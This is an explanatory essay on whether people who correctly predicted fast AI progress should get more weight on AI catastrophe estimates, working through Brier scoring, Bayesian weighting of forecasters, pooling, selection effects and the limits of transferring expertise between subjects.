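# Should people who foresaw fast AI progress be trusted more on AI catastrophe?

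## The proposal to trust people who foresaw fast AI progress

For more than a decade, a fairly small group of people has predicted that artificial intelligence would improve quickly, and many of them have warned that it might end in catastrophe. AI did improve quickly, and people now disagree about whether that correct prediction makes the warnings more believable. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews argues for believing the group. Matthews dismissed its concerns in a 2015 article for the news site Vox, but now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI, and dangers from it, over a decade ago "much, much more".

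The 2015 article came out of a conference on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out where money and effort do the most good. Matthews knew the movement mainly for malaria nets and campaigns against caged hens, and was somewhat alarmed to find that most conversations at the conference were about AI. *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), which NextBillion reposted, made two complaints. Matthews feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing the movement away from the world's poorest people. Matthews also objected to attendees' argument that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk outweighs all work on poverty, because some 10^52 people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) quotes Matthews's reply that this logic could defend just about anything. Rapid AI progress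 answers the complaint about a nonexistent technology but not the one about tiny probabilities, although the latter matters less when the people giving the warning put the chance at one in ten.

Matthews changed his mind partly because of what people at the conference went on to do. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks (the trained programs behind modern AI) and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety group Redwood Research. These careers are weak evidence about a whole community, because Matthews admits he doesn't remember everyone, and after eleven years people are likelier to remember those who became well known.

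Matthews also gave up two rules of thumb. The first was that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock, neither of which was happening in 2015. Matthews now thinks such institutions are poor at prediction or have little reason to try. The second was a distrust of anything that sounded like futurism. In the summer of 2015 nobody had yet invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so the case for transformative AI had to rest on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews writes that this kind of reasoning worked "shockingly well in this case". But Matthews also says it went badly wrong for the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, so willingness to speculate boldly is not in itself a sign of reliability.

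The essay's strongest evidence is a set of dated predictions. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made theirs about 2025 at the end of 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner made his in his 2024 report *Situational Awareness*. All of them concern AI's progress and the money behind it, not whether AI will kill anyone.

Matthews is more careful than the headline suggests. The people at the 2015 conference disagreed about AI's dangers and still do, but they shared an openness to the idea that AI would probably get better quite quickly and might reorder society. Trusting them more has moved Matthews from "outright dismissal" to "extreme skepticism" about forecasts of 30% yearly economic growth. The essay contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and trusting the group would not supply one, because its members disagree. Matthews is also now an insider, working for the grantmaker formerly known as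 Open Philanthropy, which was already concerned about AI risk before the conference.

### Being right about progress and being right about danger

Readers who responded to the essay online separated AI's progress from its risks. One former sceptic, who had thought a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, conceded that the safety community had been right about progress and had even underestimated it, but treated its effect on the risk as a separate debate. Another doubted that the community had achieved much. This reader argued that films had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and that companies selling AI had commercial reasons to make it reliable anyway. Others replied that effective altruists had helped build and staff government safety institutes and independent testing organisations.

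A reply essay by henryaj, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, goes further, suggesting that the group's foresight helped produce what it feared. Two of its members, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that turns a program that only continues text into a helpful assistant. Others worked out early how predictably language models improve with scaling (making a neural network larger and training it with more computing power and data). That predictability made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model while many colleagues doubted it would work. As henryaj concedes, all this might have happened without them.

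The group's forecasts could deserve belief even if the group did no good, since a person can foresee a danger accurately and still fail to reduce it, or make it worse. But henryaj's history is relevant to the forecasts because some of the people who expected scaling to work were in a position to make it happen. Part of their success may reflect that position more than general skill at prediction, and the position would not give them a similar advantage in predicting a catastrophe that nobody intends.

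Matthews's proposal therefore breaks into three questions:

- Should people whose predictions about AI progress came true gain weight?
- Should people whose predictions about it failed lose weight?
- Does either change apply to estimates of catastrophe?

A forecaster's weight is the share their estimate gets when someone combines several estimates into one. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, equal weights give 5.5%, and giving the higher estimate three times as much weight gives 7.75%. The right weight can depend on the question. Someone might reasonably give more weight to a forecaster who foresaw fast AI progress when predicting next year's AI systems, but not when estimating the risk of human extinction.

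### The kinds of forecast and how to score them

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Many such forecasts refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring method, which lets people compare systems and track progress over time. One example is MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A catastrophe forecast is an estimate of the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

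Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, fall between the two. The forecast dates vary with the definition used. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, gave the same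 probability and a median date of 2047.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts in the relevant fields 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The scores are:

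- for 2.3%: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- for 8.6%: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

The experts did better, but both scores are poor, since always answering 50% earns 0.25 on every question. If AI had failed to reach the gold standard, the superforecasters would have done better, with a score of about 0.0005 to the experts' 0.007. A single question is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average the score over many.

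Because the gap is squared, forecasters do best on average by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and announces p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

### The spread of catastrophe forecasts

Forecasts of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A broader panel gave lower figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year. Panel members estimated the chance that,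 by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Those last two figures are conditional risks, meaning the chance of catastrophe if AI reaches a stated level. Someone who is good at predicting AI progress can help judge which of the two scenarios is coming, but that skill alone is not enough to establish whether 2% and 10% are the right risks for them.

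Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "doom", which can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But definitions are unlikely to explain all of it. Andrew Lohn, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), cites a study in which a group of concerned participants put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, has described such numbers as wild guesses that express a gut feeling.

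Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to show how a single probability can hide how much evidence is behind it. Suppose you have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. From those, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, but it could be as low as 1/6, if none of the hidden sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all three do. With AI catastrophe, nearly all the sides are hidden. A forecaster who says 25% may have substantial evidence for and against catastrophe, or almost no evidence and a hunch about how to split the unknown between the two outcomes.

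### Why nobody can score catastrophe forecasts yet

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe have deadlines decades away, and if AI does cause extinction, no one will be left to score them. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of whose forecasts are better. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and someone who gives 0.1% both expect humanity to survive the decade. If it does, their Brier scores on that question will be 0.01 and 0.000001 (lower is better). The sceptic will be ahead, but one ordinary question about next year's benchmarks could erase that lead.

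In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that track records can't easily show who is better at forecasting rare events, even after the outcomes are known. Their thought experiment has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates the probability of every rarer event, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Under the Brier score, each would have to make around a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. The number is so large mostly because the two are assumed to forecast different sets of events, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation brings it down to something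 like a hundred thousand, which is still far too many to be practical. The example is strongest as an argument against using track records to tell a one-in-a-million estimate from a 1% estimate. A gap between 0.1% and 25% is far wider, and a few dozen comparable events would probably show which forecaster was wrong, but no comparable events exist.

Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Under reciprocal scoring, organisers reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, which they can check at once. This has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as estimating the effects of Covid-19 policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it doesn't provide comparable past events or a way to detect errors about rare ones. Forecasts of smaller harms will resolve sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026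 risk survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2035. Good scores on that question would still only measure accuracy about accidents and attacks that humanity survives.

For now, anyone who wants to rank catastrophe forecasters has to use evidence from other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such evidence carries over. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take the prediction more seriously because of that record. Matthews's proposal depends on AI progress being much more closely related to AI catastrophe than elections are to alien landings.

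## How a correct or failed prediction should change a forecaster's weight

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can also revise a forecaster's weight. After each result, multiply every forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. For two forecasters, A and B:

A's new weight = (A's old weight × A's probability) ÷ (A's old weight × A's probability + B's old weight × B's probability)

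If forecasters A and B start with equal weights, their updated weights depend only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave to it.

The olympiad forecasts from the 2022 tournament, 2.3% from the superforecasters and 8.6% from the domain experts, give a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour. If each group starts with half the weight, the superforecasters end up with 0.023 ÷ (0.023 + 0.086), or 21%, and the experts with 79%. Both groups also estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians were 0.38% and 3%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The pooled estimate of extinction then changes:

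- before the olympiad: 0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.7%
- after the olympiad: 0.21 × 0.38% + 0.79 × 3% = 2.4%

One result in a school mathematics contest has raised the estimated chance of human extinction by almost half.

The two groups' Brier scores on the olympiad question, 0.95 and 0.84, differ by much less than a ratio of 3.7. A Brier score can't get worse than 1, but under the weighting rule a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happens permanently loses all weight. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the rule in effect uses a logarithmic score. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) proves that this is the only score that fits Bayesian updating when the order of the results carries no information. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) compares models using other scores, but then the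 weights are no longer probabilities that a given forecaster is right.

Statisticians have studied how to pool expert opinion since at least 1961, when Mervyn Stone introduced the "opinion pool", according to the history in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) classified the competing methods. The calculation above uses a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities. The main alternative, a logarithmic pool, averages the logarithms of the odds, as Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. On the same extinction estimates, a logarithmic pool gives 1.1% before the olympiad and 2.0% after it. The choice of average therefore affects the pooled estimate nearly as much as the olympiad result does.

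*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes a more demanding "supra-Bayesian" approach, in which the decision maker starts with a prior belief and updates it by treating the experts' statements as data. This requires the decision maker to estimate how likely each expert would be to make a given statement under each possible truth. For extinction, that means estimating how often AI experts would say 3% if the real risk were 0.1%. Nobody has the data to do that, and the simpler rule hides this problem without solving it.

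### Four results with one cause

AI also did better than either group expected on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test on long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the scores AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
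| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1. The experts would then have more than 98% of the weight, and the pooled extinction estimate would be 3.0%, almost the same as the experts' own estimate.

That multiplication is valid only if each probability takes the earlier results into account. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes Philip Dawid's "prequential" approach, in which a forecaster predicts each outcome from all the outcomes before it. But the tournament's participants made all their forecasts in 2022. A superforecaster who later learned that AI had beaten expectations on MATH would surely have raised the odds on MMLU and the olympiad too, because better language models would score higher on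 all three.

Suppose four results all depend on whether language models improve fast. If they do, each result has a 90% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 1% chance. Sceptics think fast improvement is 10% likely and optimists think it is 25% likely. Sceptics will then give each result a probability of about 10% and optimists about 23%, close to the real groups' averages of 9.7% and 24.6%. If all four results happen, multiplying the separate ratios gives the optimists an advantage of 30 to 1. But all four are very unlikely to happen unless improvement is fast, so the correct ratio is 25% to 10%, or 2.5 to 1, and the last three results add almost nothing to the first. The real results had more separate causes than this, since a model can read well and still fail at olympiad proofs, but the true ratio is probably much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

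Forecasters can duplicate one another just as results can. In the model of *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a large number of perfectly correlated experts is no more accurate than one of them. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) likewise found that the pooled answer is quite sensitive to dependence between sources. If thirty members of a community read the same essays and talk to one another, counting them as thirty separate forecasters gives the group extra weight just for its size. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), by Yao and colleagues, shows the same effect with statistical models: adding a second copy of one imperfect model pulled the Bayesian average towards that model and made the average's predictions worse. Stacking, the method they prefer,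 chooses weights based on how well the combination predicts, and in theory the extra copy doesn't affect it.

Another difficulty is that each group figure summarises many people's answers to one question, and the same people did not always answer every question. Twenty-nine domain experts answered the extinction question, but only five answered a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI exists. Perhaps no individual expert gave both the 8.6% and the 3%, yet the weighting rule treats "the experts" as one forecaster with one model of the world, so that doing well on mathematics counts in favour of the extinction estimate.

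Statisticians make a related criticism of Bayesian model averaging, which applies the same rule to statistical models instead of forecasters. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) explains that the method assumes exactly one of the candidate models is true. With enough data, it gives nearly all the weight to a single model, even if every model is wrong. The average can then predict much worse than some other mixture would, according to *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025). In 2022 neither group of forecasters thought gold by 2025 was likely, so a 65-to-1 ratio would make the experts look nearly certain to be right when their forecast was only less wrong than the other group's.

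### Reaching a capability and surviving it

Even a perfect record on capability questions would leave a larger problem. Take any level of AI capability and split the chance of catastrophe in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability reached) × P(catastrophe if reached) + P(capability not reached) × P(catastrophe if not reached)

A result such as the olympiad gold is direct evidence only about whether AI will reach the capability. Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark score for the next twenty years and still differ a hundredfold on how likely catastrophe is if AI reaches it.

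A survey of participants after the tournament shows where the two groups disagreed. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much as that would. The table gives the respondents' medians, taken from two of Hadshar's write-ups.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
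| AGI arrives by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The extinction estimates differ by a factor of about nine. Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and disagreement about what happens afterwards accounts for a factor of six. These factors are rough because medians don't always multiply exactly, only about two dozen experts answered, and the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament did.

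If superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.225% to 1%, closing 44% of the distance to the experts' 2%. But the experts had given AGI only a 20% chance, so the same news would raise their estimate to 6%. The ratio between the groups would fall from nine to six, while the gap would grow from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If superforecasters instead adopted the experts' 20% for AGI and kept their own view of how dangerous AGI would be, their estimate would rise only to about 0.29%, closing less than 4% of the original gap.

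How much of the disagreement is about whether a milestone will arrive depends on the milestone. Forecasters in the survey also considered "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world economic output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and experts 15%, a fourfold difference. Their estimates of extinction if it happened were 1% and 3%, so more than half of the disagreement on this definition is about whether the milestone arrives. When forecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2200 given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' figure rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%, so some of the sixfold difference was about how soon a catastrophe would come.

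Superforecasters have since caught up with experts in how fast they expect AI capabilities to advance. In spring 2026 their median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that they expected AI to succeed 80% of the time by 2028 on software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median expert said 2030. If the two groups now expect much the same progress, we can't learn much from further progress about which group is right about the danger.

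In one case, the forecasters who were more confident about AI capability were less worried about catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had written a report that broke the case for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each. Carlsmith compares their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that someone could build advanced AI capable of planning and acting by 2070, against Carlsmith's 65%. They also gave higher probabilities to the premises about the incentives to build it and the difficulty of making it safe. Their combined probability for these first three premises was 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they thought failures causing over a trillion dollars of damage were much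 less likely (25% against 65%), and they gave a 5% chance that AI would go on from there to disempower humanity, against Carlsmith's 40%. Their overall estimate of catastrophe was 1%, and Carlsmith's was 5%.

If such AI arrives before 2070, the superforecasters will get 55% of the weight and Carlsmith 45%, which favours the lower estimate of catastrophe. The pooled estimate should still rise, from 3% to 4.1%, because both estimates increase once the first premise is true. Carlsmith's 5% becomes 5% ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%, and the superforecasters' 1% becomes 1.25%. The olympiad calculation left out this step. It reduced the superforecasters' weight but kept their 2022 estimate of extinction, although anyone surprised by the gold medal had a reason to revise that estimate too.

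### Partial transfer

Good capability forecasters may still deserve some extra credit on risk, because habits such as looking up base rates, noticing weak arguments and changing one's mind promptly could help with both subjects. In a simple model, ρ (rho) is the correlation between accuracy on capability questions and accuracy on risk questions. Someone who is z standard deviations above average on capability questions should on average be ρ × z standard deviations above average on risk questions.

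The formula also applies to below-average forecasters. If ρ is 0.3, someone one standard deviation below average at forecasting AI capabilities is expected to be 0.3 standard deviations below average at forecasting risk. Failed predictions about capabilities should therefore reduce a forecaster's credibility on risk, but by less than they reduce it on capabilities.

One convenient way to turn this into weights is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power ρ, which gives no update when ρ is 0 and the full Bayesian update when ρ is 1. This is a convention that no theorem requires. The table applies it to the olympiad result alone.

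| ρ | Expected position on risk questions for someone 2 standard deviations above average on capabilities | Experts' new weight | Pooled extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | average | 50% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 above (73rd percentile) | 60% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2 above (98th percentile) | 79% | 2.4% |

With ρ at 0.3, we would expect an outstanding capability forecaster to be mildly better than average at forecasting risk, with a lot of variation between individuals. If accuracy in both subjects follows a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average on capabilities would beat an average capability forecaster on risk questions about two times in three. That is a reason to favor the stronger capability forecaster when the two disagree and there is nothing else to go on, but it isn't enough to outweigh a good argument.

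*Local Prediction Pools* (2021) describes a statistical method that gives experts more weight on the kinds of cases they have predicted well before. An economist might get more weight in calm years than in crises. For AI, this would mean separate weights for benchmark scores, accidents and human extinction, but the method needs past cases of each kind, and there are none of human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with greater weight for the forecasters who do best. It describes extending such weights to long-range questions as an open problem.

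Researchers could also look for results that bear on conditional risk. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk searched together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The answer to such a question should get a larger ρ than a mathematics medal, because both sides would have agreed beforehand that it mattered.

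### Misses have to count

If a hit would raise a forecaster's weight, a miss must lower it, and before the result is known the two possible changes must cancel out on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It follows from a basic identity of probability, where H is a hypothesis and E is a possible piece of evidence:

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

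The left side is today's belief and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. Yudkowsky illustrates how people break this rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the reasoning of witch-hunters in 1631. They treated a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also treated a virtuous life as proof, because witches pretend to be good.

In the olympiad example, equal weights imply a 5.45% chance of gold, halfway between the two groups' forecasts. A gold raises the experts' weight by 28.9 percentage points, to 79%. If AI had fallen short, the experts' weight would have dropped by 1.7 points, to 48.3%, because they gave that outcome a 91.4% chance and the superforecasters gave it 97.7%. A 5.45% chance of gaining 28.9 points exactly balances a 94.55% chance of losing 1.7. Anyone who now gives the experts 79% should have been ready to cut them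 to 48% if AI had missed gold. Such small cuts are easy to forget, and people who remember the big gains from hits but overlook the small losses from many misses will trust bold forecasters too much.

Someone who privately gave gold a 50% chance held a third view, which neither group shared, and should have given that view some weight. By that estimate, they should have expected the experts' weight to rise to 64% on average, so they had no reason to start it at 50%.

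Carlsmith applies the principle to people who grow more afraid each time a better AI model comes out. In a 2023 example, someone is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should therefore be 42%. If they instead say 18% and jump to 50% when the model they expected arrives, they have learned little from it, and their earlier number was a mistake. Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake. Carlsmith's own report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance of the relevant AI by 2070, which implied about a 92% chance of safety once such AI existed. Carlsmith expected to feel less confident than that when the time came.

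A predictable increase in worry can still be reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile ahead. There is therefore an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches, without having been wrong about anything. The rise they can expect is limited, because nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

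The same discipline applies to people who warn of catastrophe. Carlsmith recalls overhearing one such person in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If fast AI progress is a reason to give a worried forecaster more weight, then slow progress, or evidence that new models are easy to control, has to be a reason to give them less.

### How luck produces good records

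The weighting rule accounts for luck if people apply it to everyone who made a forecast. But they usually apply it only to the few forecasters they have heard of, who became known because they were right.

Suppose 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions about AI. Ten of them have real skill and are right 90% of the time, and the other 990 guess at random. About 31 of the guessers will get all five right (990 ÷ 32), and so will about six of the skilled people (10 × 0.9⁵), so only 16% of the perfect records belong to someone with skill. With ten questions, about one guesser and 3.5 skilled people will have perfect records, so 78% of those records belong to someone with skill. But this assumes the ten questions are independent. If the answers all depend on whether scaling works, half of the people who guess at random whether it does, and answer every question accordingly, will get all ten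 right.

The same arithmetic affects formal comparisons. *The copier line* tests 527 entries in a forecasting benchmark against market prices and finds that 437 were clearly worse. If the other 90 were all exactly as good as the market, about two would still pass the test's threshold by chance. Noise in past scores is also a reason to be wary of elaborate weights. In his 1989 literature review, *Combining forecasts*, Robert Clemen concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with more complex ones.

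A correct call of an extreme event can even count against a forecaster. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang derived this from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) and found consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. For example, a group of 100 economists might include ten reckless ones who each predict a boom at random in half of all years. The other 90 are careful, and only one in thirty of them foresees any given boom. In a boom year, an average of five reckless economists and three careful ones will have predicted it, so most of those who were right are reckless.

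A full record quickly reveals which forecasters are reckless. Suppose a boom comes once in twenty years, and a reckless economist gives it a 50% chance every year while a careful one gives it 5%. On the boom year alone, the weighting rule favours the reckless economist by 10 to 1. Over all twenty years, if each year is independent of the others, it favours the careful one by about 20,000 to 1. Rapid AI progress was an extreme outcome by the standards of most forecasts in the 2010s, so giving extra weight to the people who predicted it requires knowing what else they predicted and how often they had announced a breakthrough that never came.

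## Which of a forecaster's beliefs earn the credit

The weighting rule credits a forecaster as a whole, but a correct prediction may support only some of the forecaster's beliefs.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a statement an "arbitrary conjunction" if its parts don't support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* gives an example: the sun is made of helium, 3 August 2017 falls on a Thursday, and 17 is a prime number. Confirming the date on a calendar makes the whole statement more probable, because it rules out one way the statement could be false, but it provides no evidence about the sun.

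Beliefs about AI can be just as loosely connected. If someone predicted fast progress and also put the conditional risk at 10%, fast progress confirms the prediction, but it supports the 10% estimate only if something connects the two beliefs.

### Track records and the boundaries of a subject

Expertise might connect correct forecasts of AI progress to reliable beliefs about catastrophe. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and suggests that their track records may be the best evidence available. He argues that a layperson can check some of that record, because a statement only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can judge later. In 2000, only people with special training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If someone keeps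 getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that they have knowledge or methods that other people lack.

Forecasts of AI progress have become easier to check. In 2015 few people could assess the argument that neural networks would write working software, but now anyone with a computer can check whether they do. Goldman adds that a correct answer is more impressive when there were a great many possible answers, as with the steps needed to land a spacecraft on the Moon. By that standard, correctly predicting that AI would improve quickly is a modest success, because someone could easily have guessed it. Correctly predicting a specific benchmark score and the date it would be reached is more impressive.

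However, Goldman infers expertise only in the subject where the person has the record. Laypeople can't yet check claims about AI catastrophe, just as they couldn't check the eclipse forecast in 2000. Goldman also tells laypeople to look for evidence of bias, and a person with a good record can still be biased. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Many people with good records on AI progress work for AI companies. An interest in believing that AI will be powerful would have pushed them towards the right answer on capabilities, but an interest in believing that their products are safe could push them towards the wrong one on risk.

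Some forecasters may also have worked out their own views on progress but borrowed their views on risk. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when one person's agreement with another is evidence. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right, but it adds nothing if Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases. A good capability forecaster who simply adopted a friend's estimate of extinction risk would have agreed whether the friend was right or wrong, so the forecaster's own record would not make that estimate more likely to be right.

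In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne is even warier of experts who give confident opinions outside their field. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested the claims and found no such effects. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is especially common with "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe similarly requires machine learning, computer security, economics, politics and probably biology.

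Experts who judge questions outside their field often say that their skills transfer. Ballantyne doubts that they usually have good reason to think so, because they have no record in the new field and too little background knowledge to apply general habits such as looking for alternative explanations. Ballantyne cites an experiment in which people who solved either the medical or the military version of a puzzle failed to solve the other, because they did not see that both had the same structure.

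Transfer is more likely when someone knows that two problems share such a structure. In a 1941 experiment, some schoolboys learned how water bends light before shooting at an underwater target, and others did not. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who understood the principle needed fewer shots to hit it again. If the water had been replaced with another liquid, those boys would have had much less reason to expect success. Predicting next year's AI models from this year's is like adjusting to a new depth, while predicting how governments will react to a dangerous model is closer to adjusting to a new liquid.

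Nobody is an expert in every field that bears on AI catastrophe, so Ballantyne's argument counts against confident sceptics as much as confident pessimists. It gives both a reason to be less certain, but no reason to prefer a 1% estimate of catastrophe to a 10% one. A capability forecaster could avoid trespassing by making only conditional claims, for example that if nobody has learned to control a certain kind of system by 2030, there will be many uncontrolled ones. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They think relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers recognise, provided the trespasser also knows how and to whom to defer. On their view, a capability forecaster who has studied safety research closely and takes its disputes seriously has a better claim to be heard on risk than one who has only watched benchmark scores.

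### Predictions made in advance

Plenty of people can now explain why AI improved so fast. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means fitting the theory to a result already known. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss, although both have given the same sequence. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so even someone who had put the chance that the second person had a reliable method at one in a billion should now be almost sure of it.

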